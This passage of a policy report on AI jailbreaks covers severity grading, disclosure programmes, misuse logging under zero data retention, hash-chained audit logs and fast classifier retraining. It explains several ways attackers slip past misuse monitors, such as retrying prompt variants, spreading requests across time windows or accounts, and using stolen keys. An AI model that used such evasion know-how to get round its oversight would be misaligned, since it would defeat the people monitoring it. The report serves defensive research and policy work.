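Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, so it falls if an expert has to pick the right answers out of many wrong ones. Ease of weaponisation depends instead on how much skill with language models an attacker needs once they have the technique.

CNAS's remaining axis, depth, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one answer from those that last through a conversation or a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft has no direct counterpart. The UK AI Security Institute's testers increased the depth of their Fable 5 jailbreak when they extended it from single questions to several steps of tool use. Anthropic's axes would capture some of that change, because a longer-lasting jailbreak can be used for more kinds of work. But depth should probably have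 its own score, since serious cyber operations take many turns.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

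### Log4Shell then and now

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in very widely used logging software, to show that a jailbreak's grade depends on its date. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have entered a vast number of systems that nobody had yet repaired.

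Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. A zero on that axis ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if the technique is public and works every time.

The 2021 case also shows why assessors may need to raise a score. A technique that finds only Log4Shell gets 0 for breadth, and also 0 for discoverability if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. The total could then be modest even though the flaw has enormous consequences. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the calculated level but never lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak finds a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses.

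This rule prevents a company from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. But someone still has to choose the four scores, and a company that wanted a lower grade could argue for lower scores, most obviously on capability gain. Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique that led to the recall would probably score zero on capability gain, so the jailbreak would be graded as informational.

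The moving baseline also makes one company's grade depend on its competitors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke each of two rival models for less than $300. If an attacker can cheaply get the same help from one of those models, a jailbreak of Fable adds less and deserves a lower grade. This is a sensible way to measure what the attacker gains on a given day, but if every developer uses its competitors' weaknesses to justify a low grade, none of them has much reason to fix its own model.

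Another problem is that the scores are added together, so a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use can get a high total even if it helps only novices, and only slightly. Assessors can raise the grade of a more dangerous secret technique but cannot lower the grade of the public one, so staff may handle the less dangerous report first.

### Who should do the grading

A developer can grade a jailbreak faster than anyone else, because it has the logs, the model and the staff who built the classifiers. It also has a reason to grade leniently, since companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, which some do and which raises the same doubts about credibility.

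The article suggests that an organisation with broader membership should own the scale, and prefers OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers jailbreaks and other problems such as corrupted training data. The article's author is a founding member of that project, along with representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. Such a group would depend less on any one vendor, though it would still include vendors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, from 0 to 10, that 0DIN uses to rank jailbreaks in its bounty programme.

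CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, assess the risk and decide when the public can safely learn about it. Under this process, someone other than Anthropic would have made the comparison with weaker models in June, ideally before the government issued its order. Politics would still affect the decision, and foreign users would have no say in a grade that could end their access. CNAS says the process would inform the government's decisions without making them.

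The history of CVSS is a reason to be cautious about any single number. A CVSS base score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the flaw could damage in a particular company. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using these scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a method that considers such circumstances. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls production systems than in a customer service chatbot, but Anthropic's four axes do not include what the model is connected to. Companies that use the models would have to adjust for that themselves, and Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, since most never adjusted CVSS scores.

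In the autumn, the Frontier Model Forum, a wider industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 10 November 2026). These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. If the Forum's members adopt them, competitors will at least describe jailbreaks in the same terms. But the Forum would be grading its own members' models, so the doubt about independence remains.

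### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

A grade is useful only if somebody reports the jailbreak first. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no safe way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

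By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both used bug bounties for jailbreaks related to CBRN weapons. A researcher had to be accepted, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit findings for grading against criteria that the company did not share with them. Anthropic's confidentiality terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed, unless it consented to disclosure. OpenAI's covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

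These terms protect the public from someone publishing a working jailbreak before the company can fix it. But they have no end date, so they still apply after that danger has passed. They also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. In ordinary software security, researchers usually accept an embargo of a few months and can privately warn other affected companies during that time. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign away that freedom just to report a company's flaws to it.

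Researchers who refuse the terms have few good alternatives. Many post their jailbreaks on X, where criminals can read them. Testing a model for harmful answers can also breach its usage policy. The legal protection companies offer people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. SpaceXAI directed researchers to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted on the report without telling him. But someone who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing further cannot know whether the company has acted, and may decide that publishing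 is the only way to get the flaw fixed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, because a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They show that AI companies worry about liability but have no direct evidence that this worry caused any company to ignore a report.

### Google's objection

Google excludes jailbreaks for a different reason. It argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' experiment with rapid response suggested.

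Each side is right about a different kind of repair. Retraining Gemini to resist prompt injection left much of the problem unsolved, while rapid response can quickly block new versions of familiar attacks. But when a problem takes years to solve, developers have reason to collect more reports, because they must rely on temporary repairs in the meantime.

Google's feedback buttons are also a poor substitute, because someone reporting a universal jailbreak needs to describe a method that works on hundreds of questions. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could mark an individual answer as unsafe but could not explain the technique that produced it. They got no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints warned that sending it did not guarantee any action.

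### Anthropic's open channel

After the recall, Anthropic opened a less restrictive route for reporting jailbreaks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs vulnerability programmes, without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Anthropic also promised that a team would watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would begin temporary repairs as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak in the most severe class.

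The channel did not cover biological or chemical weapons, for which Anthropic kept its closed bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had acted over cyber capabilities. The timing supports this explanation, but differences between the subjects could also justify different rules. A software company can patch a flaw that a published jailbreak reveals, but no equivalent patch can protect people from a pathogen. This is a good reason to keep harmful answers secret indefinitely, but a weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

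The open channel also pays nothing for reports. Anthropic's case for its 2025 safeguards relied partly on bounties large enough to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than selling it. An unpaid channel will appeal to people who want credit or already intend to help, but much less to someone who has a buyer for a jailbreak.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Ideally, a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models would report it only once. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to the CERT Coordination Center. The centre has passed reports of software flaws to affected companies since 1988, and publishes advisories after the companies fix them. FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and it works only if AI developers respond to the centre's reports.

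Developers already have a private channel for sharing jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. An outside researcher cannot rely on this channel, though, because a report reaches other members only if someone at a member company accepts it and chooses to pass it on.

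On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave published a proposal for an independent clearinghouse to do this for everybody. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The companies would then have a limited period to fix the problem. Afterwards, the researcher could publish an account of the work and collect a bounty from a fund that the companies pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

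They want developers to make some changes without waiting for the new organisation. Confidentiality terms should cover harmful answers and full prompts but allow warnings to governments and other companies, and a general description after the repair or a set period. Developers should publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overrules the expert, its leadership should have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

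The comparison with software is imperfect because a software patch normally protects the customers who install it, whereas a blocked jailbreak may still work when reworded. Even a general description of a blocked jailbreak could therefore help an attacker. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks against every major model, making it an exceptionally attractive target for thieves. It would rely on money and cooperation from the companies it grades, including some that had not yet offered researchers a usable way to report a jailbreak.

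## June to November 2026: what is logged and who may read it

AI companies can learn of jailbreaks from researchers' reports or by searching their own records of what users asked and what the models did. Those records can contain client files, medical details and unreleased source code, so many business customers had negotiated zero data retention agreements. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped honouring such agreements for its most capable models. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both introduced systems that leave the content with the customer and use software to search it for misuse.

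### Misuse logs, audit logs and staff-access logs

"Log" can refer to several records with different readers. A misuse log contains content a provider keeps to detect and investigate abuse. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its misuse logs may include prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier results. It normally keeps them for up to 30 days. A customer's audit log shows what the customer's employees and software did, such as who signed in and who created an API key. A staff-access log shows which of the provider's employees opened a customer's data, and why.

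Suppose a thief uses a bank employee's stolen API key to prepare an attack. The misuse log contains the thief's requests, and the bank's audit log may show that the employee never signed in that day. If an analyst at the provider reads the conversations, which include some of the employee's legitimate work, the bank can learn from the staff-access log who read them. An investigator needs similar facts from each log.

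| Fact | Misuse log | Customer's audit log | Staff-access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account, API key and any end-user identifier | Named employee or program | Named reviewer, and whoever approved the access |
| Time | When each request and answer passed through | When the user signed in and acted | When the reviewer opened and closed the data |
| Model and safeguard version | Which model answered and which classifier checked it | Which models and permissions the company had switched on | Which version raised the flag |
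| Classifier decision | Score, threshold and outcome | Any alert the company received | The flag that justified the access |
| Tool calls | What the model tried to do and what happened | Which files and systems the tools touched | Searches and exports the reviewer ran |
| Reviewer action | Dismissal, warning or ban | What the company's security team decided | What the reviewer read, copied and changed |

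The log has to record the classifier's version, which is easy to overlook. If a classifier allows a request on Monday and blocks the same request on Wednesday, an investigator needs the version numbers to tell whether the company updated the classifier or the classifier is inconsistent. With Claude Fable 5, the log also has to show any fallback.

### A hash chain with three entries

A log is poor evidence if the person under investigation can edit it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash, a function that turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and with a secure hash, finding a different text that produces that code would take impractically long. In a hash chain, the logging program calculates each entry's code from the entry's text and the previous entry's code.

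The codes in this example are invented and have four characters. A common real hash, SHA-256, produces 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, reviewer A opens case 12 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20, reviewer A copies three messages | 7c1e | b05d |
| 3 | 10:05, reviewer B closes case 12 | b05d | 29f8 |

Suppose reviewer A later changes "copies" to "reads" in entry 2. The code for that entry becomes, say, 61aa, which no longer matches the b05d stored in entry 3. Reviewer A could recalculate entry 3 as well, but the chain would then end in a different code, such as d493. Anyone who had saved the original final code, 29f8, would know that somebody had rewritten the log.

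If nobody else saved the final code, reviewer A could rebuild the whole chain without leaving a trace. Deleting entry 3 would also go undetected, because the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain. The provider therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone its staff cannot control, such as the customer. A hash chain makes a log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, because it reveals changes but doesn't prevent them.

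A hash chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. If reviewer A reads another case at 09:40 through a maintenance tool that writes no entry, all three codes still match, because the program calculated them only from the three entries it received. Engineers can reduce this risk by making the system write an entry before it releases the key that decrypts a conversation. If the customer controls the key, its own key service can record every request for it, and comparing the two logs would reveal any request missing from the provider's. Even then, neither log would record what someone did with a copy made after decryption.

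Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help article on the company's June policy, describes the staff-access log as "tamper-proof" and says reviewers cannot suppress or modify entries. It doesn't explain what prevents them from doing so. Eligible customers can ask for audit logs of staff access to their data, which would give them a copy to compare with Anthropic's log.

### Misuse that single requests don't reveal

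A provider with a zero data retention agreement can still run classifiers on each request while the model processes it, but it cannot examine today's request alongside last week's.

Anthropic's simplest example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. When a system checks each request separately, the attack looks like a few hundred unrelated failures and perhaps one harmless success.

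The provider may not need the text to notice this attack. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, so a burst of blocked requests from one account would be visible. The text matters more when no single message looks bad enough to flag. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together, the questions may indicate preparation for an attack.

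Stolen credentials raise a similar problem. A thief using an accountant's key may make requests that are ordinary for a programmer but very unusual for the accountant, and a monitor can recognise this only if it has a record of how the accountant normally works. Agents can also spread an attack over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

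Watching each account over time still misses an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts, as people do when they copy a model. The provider has to link the accounts first, for example through payment details, network addresses or similar text. In November, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that grouping similar queries does not reliably stop repeated jailbreak attempts, although they still consider the approach promising.

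Combining weak signals also creates new false positives. A security tester on an authorised job would probably ask both questions in Houze's example.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's new rule took effect on 9 June, the day the company released Fable 5. Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered its "covered models", meaning Mythos-class models (which include Fable) and any future models it judged similarly capable. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept content from everyone else. These organisations could keep zero retention for other models by using separate workspaces.

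By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system had flagged it. Anthropic would delete everything after 30 days except flagged content and anything the law required it to keep. Data from customers who reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform stayed with those cloud companies.

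Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but never justified choosing 30 days. An attacker can spread related questions over a longer time than any fixed period covers. If an attacker asks five questions 12 days apart, a 30-day log never contains more than three of them. A 90-day log would contain all five, but it would also expose about three times as much content if someone broke into it. Even a short period has some value, because having to wait between questions slows the attacker down.

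Many regulated businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. To let Anthropic store their data, they would have had to notify their customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some also handle privileged legal material or drug-safety reports that only authorised people may read. Axios quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. The company still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

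### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August it published OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a preview of a system called Private Safety Processing. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys.
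2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses this limited signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The customer investigates with its own records, and can choose to share content with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an investigation.

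Under this system, "zero data retention" means that OpenAI keeps no content, but a copy still exists. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, explains that this is because a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. He described the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI as a disagreement over evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

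OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper with it. Its developer documentation now lists Private Safety Processing among the available data controls and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and those who want zero retention must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

The same documentation describes two arrangements that OpenAI can impose on particular customers after giving them written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, but its staff do not read it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer approved for zero data retention can therefore lose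 it for a particular model.

For every customer, including those with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them, and staff review these images. Several features, including file storage and saved conversations, don't qualify for zero retention. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

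On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Competition may have influenced the timing, but Help Net Security reports that eight members of a risk group for large financial institutions had already spent months working on the design with Anthropic. More than 100 customers contributed, though they were mostly large companies that had chosen to take part.

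Customers can choose any of three options: storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review with no Anthropic employees involved. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic did not disclose the window's length, so a security team can't work out how slowly an attacker would have to move to avoid detection.

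Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system was in public beta for eligible organisations. According to Pogorelec, it worked on Anthropic's platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. When the monitor finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can load the case into its usual alert software and look up the conversations in its own storage.

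Eligible customers had zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 during the roughly 12 weeks between the announcement and the beta. Anthropic had called stored content essential in August, yet it went without it during this period, at least for the customers who used this exception. Anthropic probably accepted weaker detection to keep those customers, because the attacks it described are hard to recognise one request at a time. The other possibility is that the content was less important than the company had claimed.

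The table compares the three arrangements as the companies describe them.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
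| Who runs detection | Anthropic's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google-managed services |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| What the provider learns | The content of conversations its reviewers open | Category and severity, plus anything the customer shares | No conversation content through human review |

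Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether it also receives a summary of each alert under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The answer affects whether Anthropic can suspend an account when a customer ignores a serious warning.

### Confidentiality

The 30-day rule would mostly have exposed innocent people's conversations to reviewers. In the earlier example of a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 98% of the flagged requests were harmless. Anthropic can keep flagged content beyond 30 days, so an employee with an unusual but legitimate job is also more likely than others to have conversations kept longer.

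Customer-controlled storage avoids most of this exposure to the provider but creates other risks. A company that used to discard its employees' prompts may now hold a detailed collection of them, which a hacker could steal or a court could demand. The employer can also read them, subject to its own rules. The employer's access may be worse than a stranger's at Anthropic for an employee who asked Claude about a medical condition or a dispute with a manager.

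The provider may also keep more than customers assume. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about metadata, usage measurements and safety signals as well as prompts and answers, since a promise not to keep prompts doesn't cover the other information. It also recommends finding out which jurisdictions can access the infrastructure.

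Stronger confidentiality can also weaken protection for other users. Pogorelec reports that the data in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is not used to train models or classifiers. Peng and colleagues' rapid response method needs at least one example of a new attack. If a new jailbreak appears only in one customer's storage, Anthropic may have no example to train on unless that customer shares it.

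### Customers who review themselves

A customer is often the best judge of an alert. A bank, for example, knows whether it hired someone to test its network, and it has a strong interest in catching a thief who is using its API keys. For stolen credentials, sending alerts to the customer is probably better than sending them to Anthropic.

The incentives are different when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If a criminal group obtains access through a convincing front company, its own members will receive the alerts. They can ignore them and also learn from them which activities the monitor detects. A legitimate company may hesitate to investigate a senior employee or admit that one of its agents broke into another organisation. Vetting customers before giving them access reduces the danger, but doesn't help when an approved company later changes hands.

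OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI still receives the category and severity of each alert and can close an account that keeps producing serious ones. But it must decide without seeing the evidence. If an alert is wrong, the customer's best defence may be to share the conversations, which a law firm might be unable to do without breaching client confidentiality.

Customers now also need staff to review alerts, as Help Net Security points out. Large banks already have teams who investigate their own employees, but a small software company may have nobody available at night. Gogia says that customers of OpenAI's system must now gather evidence themselves, and that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record. The customer still needs its own audit log to find out who was behind a suspicious request.

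Neither company explained in its announcement whether its system can connect activity at different customers. An attacker using keys stolen from ten customers could leave only a small part of the pattern in each customer's storage. The provider could compare the alerts it receives, but it would receive none if no customer's part were suspicious enough to trigger one.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

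Customers can verify part of what they have been promised. They can see that the data is in their own storage account, check their key service's records, and withdraw the key if something looks wrong, but they can't see whether a copy remained on the provider's servers after processing. A model needs readable text to answer a question, and monitoring software normally does too, so the content is unencrypted on someone's computer at least briefly. The companies mainly promise that employees cannot look at it there.

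The technical details were not yet public when OpenAI previewed its system, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A white paper lets experts look for flaws in the design, but it can't prove that the company's servers follow it. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely feasible and that verification would be the difficult part.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, proposes technical guarantees that outsiders could audit. One is confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of a processor so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data inside. Another is remote attestation, in which the processor signs a hash of the program it has loaded. Before a customer's key service releases a key, it can check that the hash matches a version the customer trusts. If an engineer has added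 a line that copies conversations elsewhere, the hash will not match and the service can refuse to release the key.

This would let customers test part of the promise, but they would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. A matching hash shows only that the expected program is running, and it will match even if that program has a flaw. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are especially awkward for a misuse monitor because each change to the attested program produces a new hash, and someone has to inspect the new version before customers have reason to trust it.

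## 2026: how quickly a deployed safeguard can be updated

A provider that changes its safeguards slowly gives outsiders more time to inspect each version but leaves known weaknesses open for longer. The time from an attacker's first use of a jailbreak until the jailbreak stops working has six parts. The table gives invented durations for two cases that differ only in how soon the provider notices the attack.

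| Stage | What happens | Slow discovery | Fast discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices that the attack works | 480 hours | 12 hours |
| Confirmation | Staff reproduce the attack and decide that it breaks the rules | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Data generation | People or software write training examples | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Training | Engineers retrain the classifier | 12 hours | 12 hours |
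| Testing | Engineers look for missed attacks and new false positives | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Release | The new version replaces the old one on the servers | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Total | | 552 hours | 84 hours |

Cutting training from 12 hours to one would shorten the total time a jailbreak works by 13% when discovery is fast, but only 2% when it is slow. Even if data generation and training took no time at all, the jailbreak that went unnoticed for 20 days would work for 21.5 days instead of 23.

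Deploying an updated safeguard may take longer than training it. In Anthropic's 2025 test, retraining a classifier took less than an hour, but deploying it could take days.

### Sangfor's update system

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a classifier that screens prompts and answers for businesses that use language models. Its staff used to find each new threat, label examples by hand, retrain the classifier and repeat the process until it worked. They could handle three or four threats a month. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that took over most of this work in April.

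The system deals with new jailbreak techniques and with harmful subjects missing from the classifier's training. Staff find new techniques through customers' reports, their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums. Customers also report new subjects, as when a bank noticed that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling. To catch subjects that nobody has reported, software converts each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

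novelty(x) = average of [1 − cos(x, x′)] over the ten nearest training examples x′

The cosine (cos) is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, so a familiar conversation scores near zero. The software keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples, scored the same way. It groups similar conversations and alerts staff once a group reaches 30.

Updating a safeguard depends heavily on detecting new threats. AdaptiveGuard, another self-updating classifier, retrains only when prompts look unusual. Misinformation about territorial sovereignty reads like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never began an update for it. Its F1 score on that subject, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms, was 18.8. Sangfor's classifier rose from 21.6 to 99.0 after its update.

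Once staff have confirmed a threat, they give the system a description and at least 30 examples, whereas Peng and colleagues' 2024 experiment used as few as one. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the models identify the rules for disguising a request, such as the vocabulary and sentence structure of classical Chinese. They apply those rules to ordinary requests that Sangfor has already labelled, and each rewritten request keeps its label. Because harmless requests appear in the same disguise, the classifier shouldn't learn to block everything written in classical Chinese.

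For a new subject, the harmless examples have to be closer to the harmful ones. For example, the harmless counterpart to a request for gambling instructions might be a request for material discouraging gambling. If the harmless examples were about cooking, the classifier could classify every example correctly by blocking any mention of gambling.

The system then checks each example's format and label, using instructions written for that threat. It also checks the whole batch, for instance to confirm that a new jailbreak technique appears across ten categories of harm. Examples that fail go back for repair.

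Next, the system concentrates the training data on the current classifier's errors. It runs the classifier on each example eight times and marks the example as hard if the classifier is ever wrong, or if its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps all the hard examples and some easy ones. For the label that the classifier handles worse, it keeps at most one easy example for every four hard ones, and for the other label, at most one for every two.

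Suppose a batch has 2,000 examples of each label, and the classifier finds 1,500 harmful examples and 500 harmless ones hard. The system keeps 1,875 harmful examples (1,500 plus 375) and 750 harmless ones (500 plus 250), or 2,625 in total. In the real gambling update, this method produced an F1 score of 98.6, compared with 90.1 for keeping only hard examples and 97.3 for using the whole batch. For a role-play jailbreak, the method and the whole batch did equally well. The method's main benefit is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round because the system retrains on everything it has kept.

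The system starts each retraining from the original base model, then uses the test results to choose what happens next.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
| Anything else | Add a training stage that penalises misses more than false alarms |

If the system fails twice to close a threat, staff take over. Between April and June, the system closed 14 of 15 threats. Staff took over the remaining one, an attack in a language that has little text available for training. The models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

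An ordinary update took about 16 hours: two hours of human work, five to write the examples, three to check and select them, and six to train. The extra training stage brought the total to 24 hours. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand.

### From one company's filter to a frontier model

These times are counted from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time the attack had already been working. Ming and colleagues also mention a release review that can slow updates. Their system has greatly shortened the middle of the process, but the figures don't show how long customers remained exposed.

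Sangfor's classifier has 1.7 billion parameters and handles only single requests or exchanges, whereas frontier providers also have to recognise attacks spread over many turns, accounts or tool calls. Staff can easily collect 30 requests for help with gambling, but a provider may never see 30 successful jailbreaks about a particular pathogen. The provider also needs scientific experts to judge whether the answers would work.

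The tests don't measure how well an updated classifier resists attackers who adapt to it. Ming and colleagues selected six of the 15 threats and built most of the tests from Sangfor's own traffic. They also reproduced attacks from three published studies, and the final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on them. Those scores are good evidence that the classifier learned more than the wording of its training examples, but the attacks were versions of techniques covered in its training.

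A frontier provider would need to test for false positives separately. The updated classifiers blocked 1.5% of harmless requests on the gambling test and 1.7% on the role-play test. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% on real conversations, because the tests contain far more requests on these sensitive themes than ordinary traffic does. But a frontier provider could not accept such rates across all its traffic.

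### How players repaired their defences

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) examined how people respond after an attack succeeds. It used records from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and try to break into other players' accounts. Players could read the full text of every attack on their account. The records cover 563,349 attacks from June 2023 to February 2024.

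The owner returned to the game within a week after 27% of 12,531 breaches. In those cases, 32% of owners had changed their defence within an hour of the breach, 62% within a day and 78% within a week. Across all breaches, including those whose owners did not return that week, only 21% led to a changed defence within a week.

The changes seem to have helped. Attacks that closely resembled the original breach succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. Against other players over the same periods, their success rate barely changed, from 25% to 26%. The totals before and after the change cover different breaches, so Chen and colleagues also examined 203 breaches for which they had attacks on both the breached player and other players in both periods. The success rate against the breached player fell by 24.5 percentage points more than the rate against the others, with a 95%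 interval of 13.3 to 36.2 points.

Many repairs were incomplete. The exact text that had broken in still worked 36% of the time after the change, down from 86%.

The comparison is observational because players decided whether and when to change their defences, and attackers decided whether to return. If the most skilled attackers stopped attacking a player just as that player changed the defence, the success rate would have fallen even if the new defence was no better. The 203 breaches were also unusual among breaches followed by a change. Their victims had made more earlier attacks on other players (a median of 443, compared with 295 for all such breaches) and took longer to change their defence (a median of 16.8 hours, compared with 2.9). The game used 2023 models, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo, and players risked only virtual money.

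Showing players the attacks also helped some of them attack others. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had not reached them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company could describe the technique without showing the attack's full text, or withhold the text until the victim has changed the defence. Providers that send customers alerts about attacks could do the same, though less detail could slow the repair.

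### Updates that loosen a safeguard

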